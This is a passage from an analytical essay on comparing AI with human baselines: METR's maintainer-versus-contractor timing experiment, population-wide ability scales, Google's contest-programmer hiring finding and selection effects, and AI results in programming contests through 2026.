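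A more recent comparison points the same way as the institute's, though. In the summer of 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus matched ten professional forecasters against the ten best AI bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found to be well within chance. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, however, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The choice of AIs can also change a result as much as the choice of people. A team of all 274 bots, instead of the top ten, lost by about 12 points.

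### METR's contractors and maintainers

The groups in all these cases differed mainly in ability or training. METR's time horizons raise the separate issue of familiarity, because the professionals it times are skilled but new to each task. Kwa and colleagues ran a small experiment on METR's own software to find out how much familiarity matters.

Kwa and colleagues picked five recent issues, meaning requests to fix or change something, from a private code repository. The maintainers, the staff who look after the code, had resolved these issues as part of their normal work, and the AI models being tested could not have seen the solutions in training. One issue contained two unrelated jobs, so there were six tasks. The researchers recorded how long the maintainers took to finish them, and had outside contractors and three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) attempt the same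 tasks. Maintainers then graded everything by hand, as they would review a colleague's proposed change. A change scored 1 if they could merge it as it stood, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed small corrections first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

Four of the six tasks have times for both groups:

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's grade | Ratio of times | Best model's average grade |
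|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that stopped with a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16 | 0.88 |
| Change how a statistical resampling step weights its data | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 5.6 | 0 |
| One half of the two-part issue (the contractor did a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| Write simple comments in ten Python files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 19 | 0.02 |

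The maintainers needed 35 minutes for all four tasks, and the contractors needed almost six hours. Kwa and colleagues report that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The remaining two tasks took maintainers 20 minutes and nearly four hours, and no model scored above zero on either.

The models' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. For example, maintainers took 5 minutes to write the comments and contractors took 93. The model o1 had a time horizon of about 39 minutes. If its success rate fell with task length at the same pace as in the earlier GPT-5 example, it should have succeeded about 85% of the time on a 5-minute task and about a third of the time on a 93-minute one. It failed all eight attempts, which is poor by either standard but far less surprising for a 93-minute task.

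Four paired tasks are very few, and the contractors and the models struggled for different reasons. The contractors often did not know the tools. One question that came up was what DVC is (it is a program for managing data files). The models knew the tools but got lost in the larger codebase, so the two groups could stop having equal trouble once models get better at finding their way around unfamiliar code.

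Maintainers also graded more consistently than contractors. When different maintainers graded the same work, their grades correlated at about 0.9, while contractors' grades correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6. Grading took contractors 8 minutes per attempt and maintainers 3.5. A benchmark that relies on outsiders to judge work in a codebase may get noisy scores as well as long times.

### Converting contractor time into maintainer time

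If we take the factor of 5 to 18 at face value, a time horizon of two contractor-hours becomes 120/18 ≈ 7 to 120/5 = 24 maintainer-minutes. An AI that headlines describe as doing two hours of professional work would then save the person in charge of the code less than half an hour.

Applying the same factor to long tasks would be a mistake, because much of a stranger's extra time is likely spent getting to know the code, which only has to happen once. If that takes 75 minutes, a 5-minute fix takes a stranger 80 minutes, or 16 times as long, while an eight-hour job takes nine and a quarter hours, or 16% longer.

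Kwa and colleagues have a little evidence for this pattern from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real fixes to open-source software. Its makers had annotators estimate how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors attempted four fixes from the "under 15 minutes" category and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean of these times is 33 minutes, more than eight times the 3.9 minutes that Kwa and colleagues had assigned to the category. On two tasks from the one-to-four-hour category, the contractors took 132 minutes on average, only 10% more than the assigned 120.

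On this evidence, converting from strangers' time to insiders' time shrinks a week-long time horizon proportionally much less than a two-hour one. But some context takes far longer than 75 minutes to acquire. Kwa and colleagues point out that newly hired junior engineers often need weeks before they contribute much. In AI research, strangers don't know which ideas a team has already tried and why they failed, and they can't learn all of that from the code. The gap between insiders and strangers could stay large even on long research projects. METR's experiment cannot show whether it does, because none of its paired tasks took a maintainer more than 20 minutes.

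The choice of human times can also change the apparent speed of progress. On SWE-bench Verified, with the annotators' estimates, the time horizon rose from 0.83 minutes for Claude 3 Opus to 51 minutes for o1, a factor of about 60. On METR's own tasks, with contractors' times, it rose from 6.4 to 39 minutes, a factor of 6. The doubling times for models of this period were about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and 143 days on METR's tasks. The tasks also differ, but Kwa and colleagues think the annotators' estimates are part of the reason. Those estimates were far too short for the easy fixes, which made the weaker models look worse and progress look faster. Changing the reference population leaves the growth rate the same only if it changes all the times by the same factor.

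The same contractors would have produced different task lengths under different rules. For most of the longer tasks, METR paid bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other contractors, which made it profitable to guess quickly or to give up on a hard task and move on to another. Because failed attempts do not count towards task lengths, Kwa and colleagues expect the longest tasks to look shorter than they are.

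Kwa and colleagues also fitted a time horizon to the contractors themselves, as though they were an AI model. It was about 1.5 hours, although the contractors were paid for up to eight hours per task. Read literally, this would mean that GPT-5, with a time horizon of 137 minutes, had overtaken experienced professionals by August 2025. The researchers warn against that reading because many of the human failures came from the payment scheme, boredom or a mismatch between the person and the task.

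In a sample of 50 recordings, contractors on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. An employee fixing the same thing at work would skip most of that, so this overhead lengthens the measured times for short tasks. METR's contractors are also probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the measured times. The contractors' missing context and extra skill partly offset each other, but are unlikely to cancel exactly.

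### Measuring AI against everyone

One response to all this is to stop choosing groups and compare AI with humanity as a whole. Romero and colleagues propose a scale on which each level corresponds to the share of the world's population that would succeed:

$$L = -\log_B(p)$$

Here *p* is the share of people who would get a question right and *B* is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question is at level 1 if one person in ten can answer it, level 2 if one in 100 can, and level 5 if one in 100,000 can. The scale converts a model's benchmark result into a measure of how rare its ability is among people, which makes results from different benchmarks comparable.

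Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world, so the researchers estimate *p*, the share of the world's population that would answer a question correctly. They start with questions for which some group's success rate is recorded, taken from school assessments such as PISA, which tests 15-year-olds, and from open reasoning tests. A language model rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. In a separate prompt, the researchers give the model the question, a description of the people who took the test and those people's success rate, and ask it to estimate *p*, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and language. To check the method, they had the model predict a whole sample's results from those of one subgroup. With the best prompts, the predictions had low errors and mostly kept the questions in the right order of difficulty.

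This is a sensible way to correct for the fact that test-takers are usually young and well educated. Its logarithmic scale also distinguishes between people above the 99th percentile better than percentiles do. But the check covers only groups that appear in the data. Estimating how all adults would do from pupils' results is a moderate extrapolation, while estimating what one person in ten million can do is a much bigger one, and school tests contain almost no information about it.

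Another difficulty is that a level on the world scale mixes rarity of training with rarity of talent. Suppose one person in 200 can program. An exercise that half of all programmers can solve then has *p* = 0.25%, which puts it at level 2.6. A problem that only one programmer in a hundred can solve is at level 4.3. Most of the easy exercise's level comes from how few people have learned to program, not from how hard the exercise is for those who have.

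*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, from Google DeepMind, takes the simpler approach of comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and reports the percentage of the sample that an AI outperforms on each. An AI above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample in each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. The result is easier to trust than a world-population estimate because it doesn't depend on a language model's estimates about people. Reporting each faculty separately would also expose weaknesses that an average hides.

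The proposed sample has limited use for measuring the highest levels of human ability. According to the proposal, a practical sample is unlikely to capture the full range of ability, and its best score should not be used as a yardstick because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. A sample of 1,000 people has about a 1% chance of including anyone with a one-in-100,000 skill, and researchers would have to test a million people to expect ten with that skill.

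### When only a few people have the skill

Neither proposal would help much with the thresholds for AI R&D. Those depend on whether AI can replace or greatly speed up the staff of a few companies, a tiny and highly selected part of the population. An AI could outperform 99.9% of adults in every faculty and still be less useful to such a company than its weakest research engineer. In the invented example, AIs at 2.5 and 4 rank almost the same against crowdworkers, even though most of the professionals score between them. On a scale for everyone, the whole range that matters for these thresholds could fit into the last fraction of a percentile. The logarithmic scale could in principle show differences within that range, but there is almost no data there.

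*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* acknowledges that tests of separate faculties are no substitute for testing a system on the work someone intends to use it for.

Population-wide scales are more useful when the risk is that many people will gain a harmful ability that few have now. If one person in 10,000 can do something harmful, about 800,000 people worldwide can do it, and an AI that helps anyone do it multiplies that number. This risk depends on how rare the skill is in the whole population, even if it is rare partly because few people are trained in it. A test of the specialists would still be necessary to establish whether the AI has the skill at all.

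Specialists are expensive and scarce, and a baseline built on a handful of them is noisy. ForecastBench had an average of only eight superforecasters on each question, and as few as three on some. But evaluators can test a large share of a small population. A company with 500 researchers can learn a good deal about them by testing 50, and those 50 don't need to resemble anyone outside the company.

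METR's small experiment suggests a way to do this with little extra work. The maintainers' times came from work they had to do anyway, and grading a model's attempt took them a few minutes. Any AI company could log how long its engineers and researchers take on ordinary tasks, give its models the same tasks, and publish the results next to the times of skilled outsiders. If the two sets of times led to very different conclusions about a model, readers would at least know how much the milestone depended on the choice of people.

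## Whether contest success predicts job performance among human programmers

A contest win is evidence about the risk thresholds only if contest skill correlates with job skill. Employers could check this for human programmers, because they can find out which employees entered contests and how well each one performed on the job. Few of their findings are public, and the best-known one, from Google, disappeared when Google collected more data.

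### The Google finding

Peter Norvig, then a director of research at Google, gave a lecture called "How Computers Learn" in Vienna in March 2015 (Vitt, *Vienna Gödel Lecture 2015*, 2015). Answering a question, he said Google had applied machine learning to its own hiring, and being a contest winner had surprisingly turned out to be a negative factor for job performance. He suggested that winners get used to producing solutions fast, whereas people did better at Google if they were reflective and made sure things were right. Bloggers have repeated the remark since, sometimes as advice not to hire contest programmers.

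Most of the public detail about the model comes from Bartholomew Furrow, a former engineering lead for Code Jam, Google's programming contest. In *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*, Furrow (2017) writes that a Google team built the model in the mid-2000s to find out which features of employees predicted good performance. Each feature got a positive or negative score, and taking part in programming contests got a negative one.

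According to Furrow, the model had no feature for doing well in contests, only for taking part, so the winner of the TopCoder Open, a major international contest, got the same label as someone who had lost a weak regional round of the ICPC. Some people list very poor contest results on their résumés. If this account is right, the model's results don't show how contest winners in particular perform on the job, although Norvig's remark was about winners.

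The negative score is also hard to interpret because the model's features overlapped. Furrow compares it with a model that predicted clicks on advertisements. In that model, the feature "user and advertiser are both in Germany" might lower the predicted chance of a click by 10%, but only because another feature, "user is in Germany and the advertisement has a German word in it", had already raised it by 20%. Taken alone, the first feature suggests that Germans avoid German advertisers. Similarly, the model might have raised the scores of contest entrants at Google for a strong computer science degree, then lowered them by a smaller amount for the contest feature.

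Furrow adds, as hearsay, that senior engineers hammered the team with questions when it presented its findings, and that the project ended soon afterwards.

It isn't clear which data the team used. In the summer of 2006, Google asked everyone who had worked there for at least five months to fill in a 300-question survey, according to newspaper passages quoted in *Deriving Talent, Algorithmically* (2007). The team may have used this survey, since the date fits, but Furrow doesn't mention it.

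Norvig later withdrew the claim. In a Hacker News comment that another user identified as his, he explained that the correlation was real in a small initial data set but "went away" with more data. He concluded that anyone who collects data on many rare events will find some spurious correlations and can make up a story about them. In a survey of 300 questions, about 15 answers would pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance even if none had anything to do with performance. Contest winners are rare even at Google, so a few bad performance reviews could have produced the original result.

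### How hiring can reverse a correlation

Even if the negative correlation had held up, it would have been poor evidence about programmers in general, because Google's employees had all passed a demanding hiring process. In *Hiring*, Norvig (2006) wrote that the company's rule at the time was to hire only candidates who were better than the average current employee.

Contest results were part of that filter. Furrow thinks Google gave them too much weight in the early 2000s, and uses himself as an example. With a physics degree, no experience and a good finish in Code Jam, he got an internship after a single phone interview. He compares the company to a basketball team that recruits half its players through scouts and the other half from a list of the country's highest jumpers. The best jumpers on that team will be its worst players, even though jumping helps in basketball.

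This is a selection effect, a correlation that appears or changes because we only look at people who passed a filter. A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Each applicant has a contest skill *C* and a job skill *J*, which stands for everything else the employer wants. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation among applicants is *r*. The employer hires the 10% of applicants with the highest *C* + *J*.

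The calculation is easiest with the sum and the difference of the two skills:

$$S = C + J, \qquad D = C - J$$

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = 2(1+r), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(D) = 2(1-r), \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(S,D) = \mathrm{Var}(C) - \mathrm{Var}(J) = 0$$

With bell curves, zero covariance means that *S* and *D* are independent. Hiring by the sum therefore leaves the difference exactly as spread out as it was among applicants. But the sums of the people hired are much closer together, since they all come from one end of the curve. The variance of *S* shrinks by a factor

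$$k = 1 - \lambda(\lambda - z)$$

where *z* is the cutoff and *λ* the average among those above it, both in standard deviations. For the top 10%, *z* is 1.282 and *λ* is 1.755, so *k* is about 0.169.

To get back to the two skills, note that *C* is (*S* + *D*)/2 and *J* is (*S* − *D*)/2. Their covariance is therefore a quarter of Var(*S*) − Var(*D*), and each has a variance of a quarter of Var(*S*) + Var(*D*). Dividing one by the other gives the correlation among the people hired:

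$$r_{\text{hired}} = \frac{k(1+r) - (1-r)}{k(1+r) + (1-r)}$$

If the skills are unrelated among applicants, the correlation among those hired is (0.169 − 1)/(0.169 + 1), or −0.71. If the skills have a correlation of 0.5 among applicants, it is (0.254 − 0.5)/(0.254 + 0.5), or −0.33. In the second case, a manager who looked only at colleagues would conclude that contest programmers make worse employees, although among applicants they are clearly better than average.

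| Correlation among applicants | Top 50% hired | Top 10% hired | Top 1% hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.47 | −0.71 | −0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | −0.33 | −0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.21 | −0.07 |

This is because anyone hired with a weak contest record must have been strong in some other way, while someone with a strong record could be hired with fewer other strengths.

Erik Bernhardsson made the same argument with simulations in *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good on the job*, and showed that the correlation depends heavily on how much weight the employer gives to contests. When the company hired perfectly for "what really matters", the correlation among its employees was still positive, at almost 0.2. It became negative when the company gave contests too much weight. Similarly, in the model above with *r* at 0.5, hiring the top 10% on job skill alone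 leaves a correlation of 0.23, but giving contest skill a sixth of the weight of job skill reduces it to zero.

Bernhardsson does not conclude that employers should ignore contests. Employers can see only rough indicators of what matters, so any indicator that correlates with performance deserves some weight, but not too much.

Other well-known Google findings have the same weakness. In a 2013 New York Times interview, *In Head-Hunting, Big Data May Not Be Such a Big Deal*, the company described university grades and test scores as worthless for hiring, except for a slight correlation among new graduates. But according to headhunters quoted in *Deriving Talent, Algorithmically*, Google had for years turned away most engineers with a grade average below 3.7 out of 4. It could learn little about how engineers with a 2.5 would have performed by comparing employees with a 3.7 to employees with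 a 3.9.

### How accurate hiring is

The derivation assumes that the employer can see both skills perfectly, but real employers can't. The selection effect is weaker when hiring is less accurate. Psychologists have studied the accuracy of hiring for about a century, usually as predictive validity, which here means the correlation between a score at hiring and later job performance.

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research on how well hiring methods predict job performance. Work samples, in which applicants do a piece of the actual job, were the best predictor, slightly ahead of tests of general mental ability and structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions and scoring. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered most of these estimates in a 2022 revision.

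| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The disagreement is largely about the selection effect. Researchers can measure job performance only for people who were hired, so they adjust the correlation upwards to estimate what it would be among all applicants. Sackett and colleagues found that earlier summaries had taken the size of this adjustment from studies that tested applicants and applied it to studies that tested existing employees, which were about 80% of the total. Most of those employees had been hired without the test, so the hiring process had narrowed the range of their scores much less. Some other psychologists think the revised adjustment is too small.

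Newer data suggest that general ability matters even less, with a validity of 0.23 across 113 studies from this century. One proposed reason is that jobs now involve more teamwork, which depends less on ability. Validity also varies widely around the averages. For structured interviews, the middle 80% of true values run from 0.18 to 0.66, so an interview that predicts performance well at one company may be nearly useless at another.

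These figures allow a more realistic calculation for Google. Let *a* be the correlation of the employer's overall hiring score with contest skill, and *b* its correlation with job skill. Contest skill and job skill then have a negative correlation among the people hired if

$$r < (1-k)\,a\,b$$

Suppose Google hired the top 10% of applicants, relied heavily on contest-like skill (*a* = 0.7), and judged job skill as well as a typical structured interview does (*b* = 0.42). A positive correlation among applicants could then become negative among employees if it was below 0.83 × 0.7 × 0.42, or about 0.24. Sackett and colleagues estimate that six common methods together reach a *b* of 0.61, which would raise this limit to 0.35. A correlation of 0.5 among applicants would stay positive in both cases. With the structured-interview figure, it would be about 0.36 among employees, or 0.28 after allowing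 for noise in managers' ratings.

Google's hiring process could easily have hidden or reversed a modest advantage for contest programmers, but probably not a large one. The vanished correlation is therefore weak evidence against a strong link between entering contests and good work among people who apply to such companies. It cannot show that contests make anyone a worse engineer, and it is almost no evidence about champions, because the model lumped all entrants together. The selection effect also doesn't prove that the link among applicants was positive, since hiring would have turned a correlation of zero negative too.

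### Where a contest fits among hiring tests

A programming contest is partly a work sample, because contestants write real programs, and partly a test of general ability. It is a narrow work sample because it leaves out much of an ordinary job. Sackett and colleagues found that the methods most specific to a job, such as work samples and job knowledge tests, tend to predict performance better than measures of general traits. A contest should therefore predict an engineer's job performance less well than a day spent working on the company's own code would.

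Psychologists also distinguish maximum performance, which people reach when they try their hardest for a short time under observation, from typical performance over months. Sackett and colleagues expect general ability to matter more for maximum performance, because typical performance also depends on how much effort people usually make. A five-hour final measures maximum performance, but employers mostly pay for typical performance.

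Many technology companies interview candidates with short algorithm problems similar to the easier problems in contests. Brown and Vaishampayan (2025) argue in *Towards Evidence-Based Tech Hiring Pipelines* that companies lack evidence that these interviews identify good engineers. They cite research in which candidates performed worse when watched. They also cite the case of Max Howell, who created Homebrew, a tool that most Google engineers used, but was rejected by Google after he could not invert a binary tree on a whiteboard. Howell's case shows that such interviews can reject a capable person, but not how often they do.

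Romaniuk (2026), in *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers*, reviewed 945 public practice questions and found that most of the knowledge they tested has a plausible use in an ordinary software project. The study did not test whether performance on the questions predicts who will do such a project well, which is a much stronger claim.

### Following contestants into their careers

In *From Code to Career*, Akib, Muhammed and colleagues (2025) linked the records of 625 Codeforces users to their job status and trained a model to predict job status from those records. The model classified 88.8% of users correctly among four categories, compared with 53% for always guessing the most common category. Users with higher ratings tended to have better jobs.

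This evidence is about who gets a job rather than how well they do it. Companies that set algorithm problems in interviews will hire contest programmers whether or not the skill is useful on the job, and some recruit from contests directly. One engineer interviewed by Google first heard from one of its recruiters because of a Code Jam result. The lowest category, "needs further practice", also sounds more like a judgment of someone's programming than a job status. If skill was used to assign the labels, predicting them from contest records is much less impressive.

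In *A theory on individual characteristics of successful coding challenge solvers*, Wyrich, Graziotin and Wagner (2019) gave 32 software engineering students in Stuttgart three problems, with 15 minutes for one and 25 for each of the others. Those who did better had higher exam grades and more programming experience, which an employer would like. But they also scored lower on conscientiousness in a personality questionnaire, and conscientiousness is associated with good job performance (Schmidt and Hunter put its validity at 0.31). The conscientiousness result would fit Norvig's original explanation, but with 32 students and many traits to compare, it could just as easily be another of the chance correlations he later warned about.

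The best evidence linking contest success to research comes from school olympiads. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) matched medallists in five subjects to the winners of 126 major awards in science, mathematics and engineering between 2010 and 2023. Gold medallists at the IOI, the informatics olympiad, were about 17 times as likely to win a major prize as people with undergraduate degrees from ten of the world's leading universities.

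No employer had filtered these medallists, so the selection effect that distorts the Google data matters much less here. The comparison group was also strong, which makes the factor of 17 more striking. But only about one graduate in 4,100 won a prize, so even 17 times that rate is roughly one gold medallist in 240. Prizes also measure extraordinary success, and contest skill could help a few people reach the very top without predicting much about how an ordinary research engineer performs.

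Medals in mathematics predicted prizes far better than medals in programming. Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad were about 70 times as likely to win a prize as the graduates. This is partly because many of the prizes are for mathematics, but mathematics contestants also won 11 prizes in other fields, while informatics contestants won 10 in all fields combined. That would be surprising if practice at programming were the main thing that carried over into research. It seems more likely that both olympiads select unusually able teenagers, and that the mathematical one, which is older and draws on more pupils, selects more of them.

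Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work that fits this reading. Among mathematics contestants who scored close to a medal boundary, those who got the higher medal were no more likely to pursue a PhD than those who just missed it, so the medal itself apparently had little effect.

### Champions in AI laboratories

Several leaders of AI companies are former contestants. Jakub Pachocki, who won Code Jam in 2012, was OpenAI's chief scientist in 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). Agarwal and colleagues name Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman as members of OpenAI's founding team who took part in olympiads. Marcin Andrychowicz, an early hire, had three IOI gold medals, according to OpenAI's *Team update*.

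These careers show that contest skill and outstanding AI work can go together. Measuring how often they do would require counting the champions who tried AI research and did nothing remarkable, and the leading researchers who never entered a contest. The company mentioned the medals when it introduced its new staff, so it evidently valued them. A laboratory that recruits medallists will have medallists among its leaders even if the medallists are no better than its other researchers.

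Even a strong correlation between contest success and job performance would not make the best contestants the best researchers. *Why the tails come apart* explains that when two measures are correlated, the people at the extreme of one are usually not at the extreme of the other. If contest and job skill had a correlation of 0.5, programmers 3 standard deviations above average in contests would average 1.5 above in job skill. That is better than 93% of programmers but far below the best in the world.

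### Why the correlation may not hold in machines

A correlation between contest success and job performance among people need not hold for AI models. Someone who does well in contests is probably a quick reasoner. They have also had the persistence to practise for years, and have written and debugged a great deal of code. An employer who hires a contest winner is mostly hoping for these qualities, but a developer can train a model directly for contests without first giving it all of them.

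A small extension of the earlier model makes the problem clearer. Suppose contest skill is the sum of a general ability *g* and a contest-specific skill *s*, while job skill is the sum of the same *g* and a job-specific skill *t*:

$$C = g + s, \qquad J = g + t$$

If the three parts are independent and vary equally among people, contest score and job skill have a correlation of 0.5. A person with a contest score of 4 probably owes about half of it to general ability, so the best guess for their job skill is 2. If a developer raises a model's *s* from 0 to 4 by training on contest problems and leaves *g* and *t* at 0, the model also scores 4 in contests, but its job skill is 0. The correlation still holds among people, but it doesn't apply to a model that got its score in a different way.

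People can also specialise, but they have limited time, and those with little general ability rarely get far. A developer, by contrast, can have a model make an enormous number of attempts at contest problems, because a computer scores each one. Ficek and colleagues, cited earlier on the IOI's rules, set out to train models to perform at gold-medal level in these contests.

Persistence is probably the human quality for which a model's contest result provides the least evidence. A teenager who wins a gold medal has kept working at something difficult for years, whereas a model's win shows that it can solve a set of problems within a few hours. That gives little reason to expect the model to keep a messy research project on track for several weeks.

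Work samples suffer less from this problem. They predict performance partly because the task overlaps with the job, and that overlap exists whether a person or a model does the task. This is a reason to give more weight to tests on real engineering and research tasks when judging AI, even where a contest would be reasonable for judging a human applicant.

The strongest reply is that models may have a general factor too. Perhaps the easiest way to make a model win contests is to make it better at reasoning, which also improves its other work. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, gives some support for this. OpenAI's models reached gold-medal level at the IOI through more reinforcement learning, without hand-designed contest strategies. The company also said that it entered the 2025 ICPC with general-purpose models, none of them trained specifically for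 that contest.

In terms of the model above, the reply is that training raises *g* along with *s*. If both rise by 2, an AI with a contest score of 4 has the same expected job skill as a person with that score. If *g* rises by 3 and *s* by 1, the AI's expected job skill is higher than that person's. The disagreement is about how much of an AI's contest score comes from *g* and how much from *s*. The tendency of scores on different benchmarks to rise together from one AI model to the next cannot settle this alone, because newer models usually get more of every kind of training. A more direct test is to train an AI on contest problems and little else, and see whether its other work improves.

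## What AI systems have won in programming contests, and against whom

In a little over four years, AI systems went from the middle of the rankings in online programming contests to first place against the best contestants in the world. Their opponents and the amount of computation behind each result also changed during that time.

| Date | Contest | People | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Ten Codeforces contests, simulated | Over 5,000 entrants each | AlphaCode, slightly below the median |
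| 2024 | IOI | School pupils | OpenAI, just short of bronze |
| July 2025 | AtCoder heuristic final | 12 finalists | OpenAI, second |
| Summer 2025 | IOI | 330 pupils | OpenAI, sixth |
| September 2025 | ICPC World Finals | 139 university teams | OpenAI, all 12 problems; best team 11 |
| July 2026 | AtCoder finals, both divisions | 12 finalists each | OpenAI, first in both |
| August 2026 | IOI | Nearly 400 pupils | Nvidia, above the champion (unofficial) |

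### From AlphaCode to o3

DeepMind's AlphaCode was the first system to compete at the level of an ordinary contestant. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) simulated its entry in ten recent Codeforces contests, where it finished on average in the top 54.3%. They also estimated its rating at 1238, which placed it above 72% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. Li and colleagues suspect the two figures differ because stronger contestants enter more often and so make up a larger share of each contest.

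AlphaCode generated up to a million programs for each problem, according to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. It threw out the ones that failed the worked examples in the problem statement, grouped the rest by how they behaved, and submitted at most ten.

OpenAI got much better results with reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had a Codeforces rating of 808. The reasoning model o1 reached 1673, and by February 2025 an early version of o3 had reached 2724, ahead of 99.8% of competitors.

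In between, OpenAI tried a live contest, the 2024 IOI. It gave o1 extra training on programming problems and designed a procedure for choosing what to submit. The resulting system, o1-ioi, had ten hours in total and 50 submissions per problem, the same as the pupils. For each problem, it generated 10,000 candidate programs, ran them on test inputs it had written, grouped the programs with identical outputs and submitted the most promising. It scored 213 points out of 600, which put it at the 49th percentile.

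With 50 randomly chosen submissions per problem, o1-ioi would have averaged only 156 points, so careful selection added almost 60 points. But with 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it would have scored 362, just above the gold threshold of about 360. Its candidates evidently included many correct programs that its selection method missed.

OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems, and it scored 396 within the 50-submission limit. It chose its submissions from about 1,000 candidates by a crude rule, taking those that had used the most computation. During training, o3 had also learned to write a slow, simple program and check its fast program's output against the slow one's, though nobody had designed it to do so.

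### What olympiad medallists found in 2025

By OpenAI's figures, very few people could still beat the best models. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues questioned this in *LiveCodeBench Pro* (June 2025). They collected 584 contest problems during the contests, before solutions appeared online, and had olympiad medallists classify them.

A problem's difficulty rating is the rating of a contestant who has an even chance of solving it. The best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, had one attempt at each problem and no tools. It solved 83% of the problems rated up to 2000, 53.5% of those between 2000 and 3000, and none above 3000. Its overall rating was 2116, about 600 points below what OpenAI had reported for o4-mini. Under the standard Elo formula from chess, a player rated 600 points lower than an opponent can expect to win about 3% of the available points against them.

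Extra attempts account for much of that gap. A version of o4-mini with a smaller reasoning budget went from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten, though it still solved none of the hard problems. Zheng and colleagues guess that the remaining 400 or so points came from tools such as a terminal, which lets a model run its program before submitting it.

The medallists also reviewed, line by line, 125 failed submissions by o3-mini, another OpenAI model, and 125 by people with similar ratings. The model made 34 more errors than the people in the logic of its algorithms, but 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code. It also failed the examples printed in the problem statement 45 more times. People can catch these failures by running their programs on the examples, but o3-mini had no way to run its own.

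Models did best on problems that call for a known technique, such as a standard data structure, and worst on problems that depend on one unexpected observation, after which the program is short. In one problem of the second kind, two players take turns repainting a row of coloured cells. The solver has to compute small cases, notice that the results repeat every 34 cells, and use that to solve rows of half a million cells.

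Percentiles from different sources may not be comparable. Zheng and colleagues put a model rated 804 ahead of 29% of contestants, while OpenAI put GPT-4o, rated 808, ahead of only 11%, evidently because they counted different sets of users.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AetherCode*, also found a large gap between models and top contestants. o4-mini-high solved 35.5% of their 456 olympiad and university contest problems at the first attempt. They argued that other benchmarks overstated AI's ability because weak test cases let wrong programs pass. But they capped each answer at 32,768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model from 2026, uses about 86,000 on average for IOI problems, so the cap may have lowered the 2025 models' scores.

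Later results have made most of these verdicts out of date. Ficek and colleagues report that GLM-5.2 now solves 84% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro on the first attempt. In live contests, AI systems soon solved problems that no person present solved. The medallists' analysis is still a good account of how early-2025 models failed with a single attempt and no tools.

### The finals of 2025 and 2026

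In July 2025 OpenAI entered a model in the AtCoder heuristic final, which it also sponsored. ITC.ua's *Humans are still better* describes the task as planning a robot's path on a 30-by-30 grid in as few moves as possible. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* gave contestants ten hours, enough for about 120 submissions at one every five minutes.

The model ran without human help for all ten hours, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, and led for most of them. Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI engineer known as Psyho, overtook it near the end. His score was about 9.5% higher than the model's, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions*. That percentage is hard to interpret because each heuristic problem has its own scoring formula, so a 9.5% lead could be large on one problem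 and tiny on another.

OpenAI's models were not yet good enough for AtCoder's algorithm division that year, but they did well against students. At the 2025 IOI, an OpenAI system placed behind only five of the 330 pupils. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Google reasoning models achieve gold-level scores in ICPC coding contest* (2025) reports that 139 teams competed in the ICPC World Finals on September 4. OpenAI's system had the same five hours as the teams and sent its programs to an official judge. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, GPT-5 and an unreleased model both wrote candidate solutions, and the unreleased model chose which ones to submit. GPT-5 supplied the solutions to eleven of the twelve problems, and the unreleased model solved the last one on its ninth submission. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten,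 including one that no team solved.

Sakana AI, a smaller company than OpenAI, won a heuristic contest before OpenAI did. Its agent came first in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, a four-hour online event, ahead of 804 people. The run cost about $1,300, and the agent found a better method than the one the problem's authors had in mind.

By the 2026 AtCoder finals, some contestants had got used to competing with AI. In a profile AtCoder published for the event, a finalist in the heuristic contest answered a question about which competitive programmer they respected with "ChatGPT Pro was added to the list".

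The organisers had picked a heuristic problem that they thought would favour people, but OpenAI's system won by a wide margin. Psyho told Understanding AI that people would probably need at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

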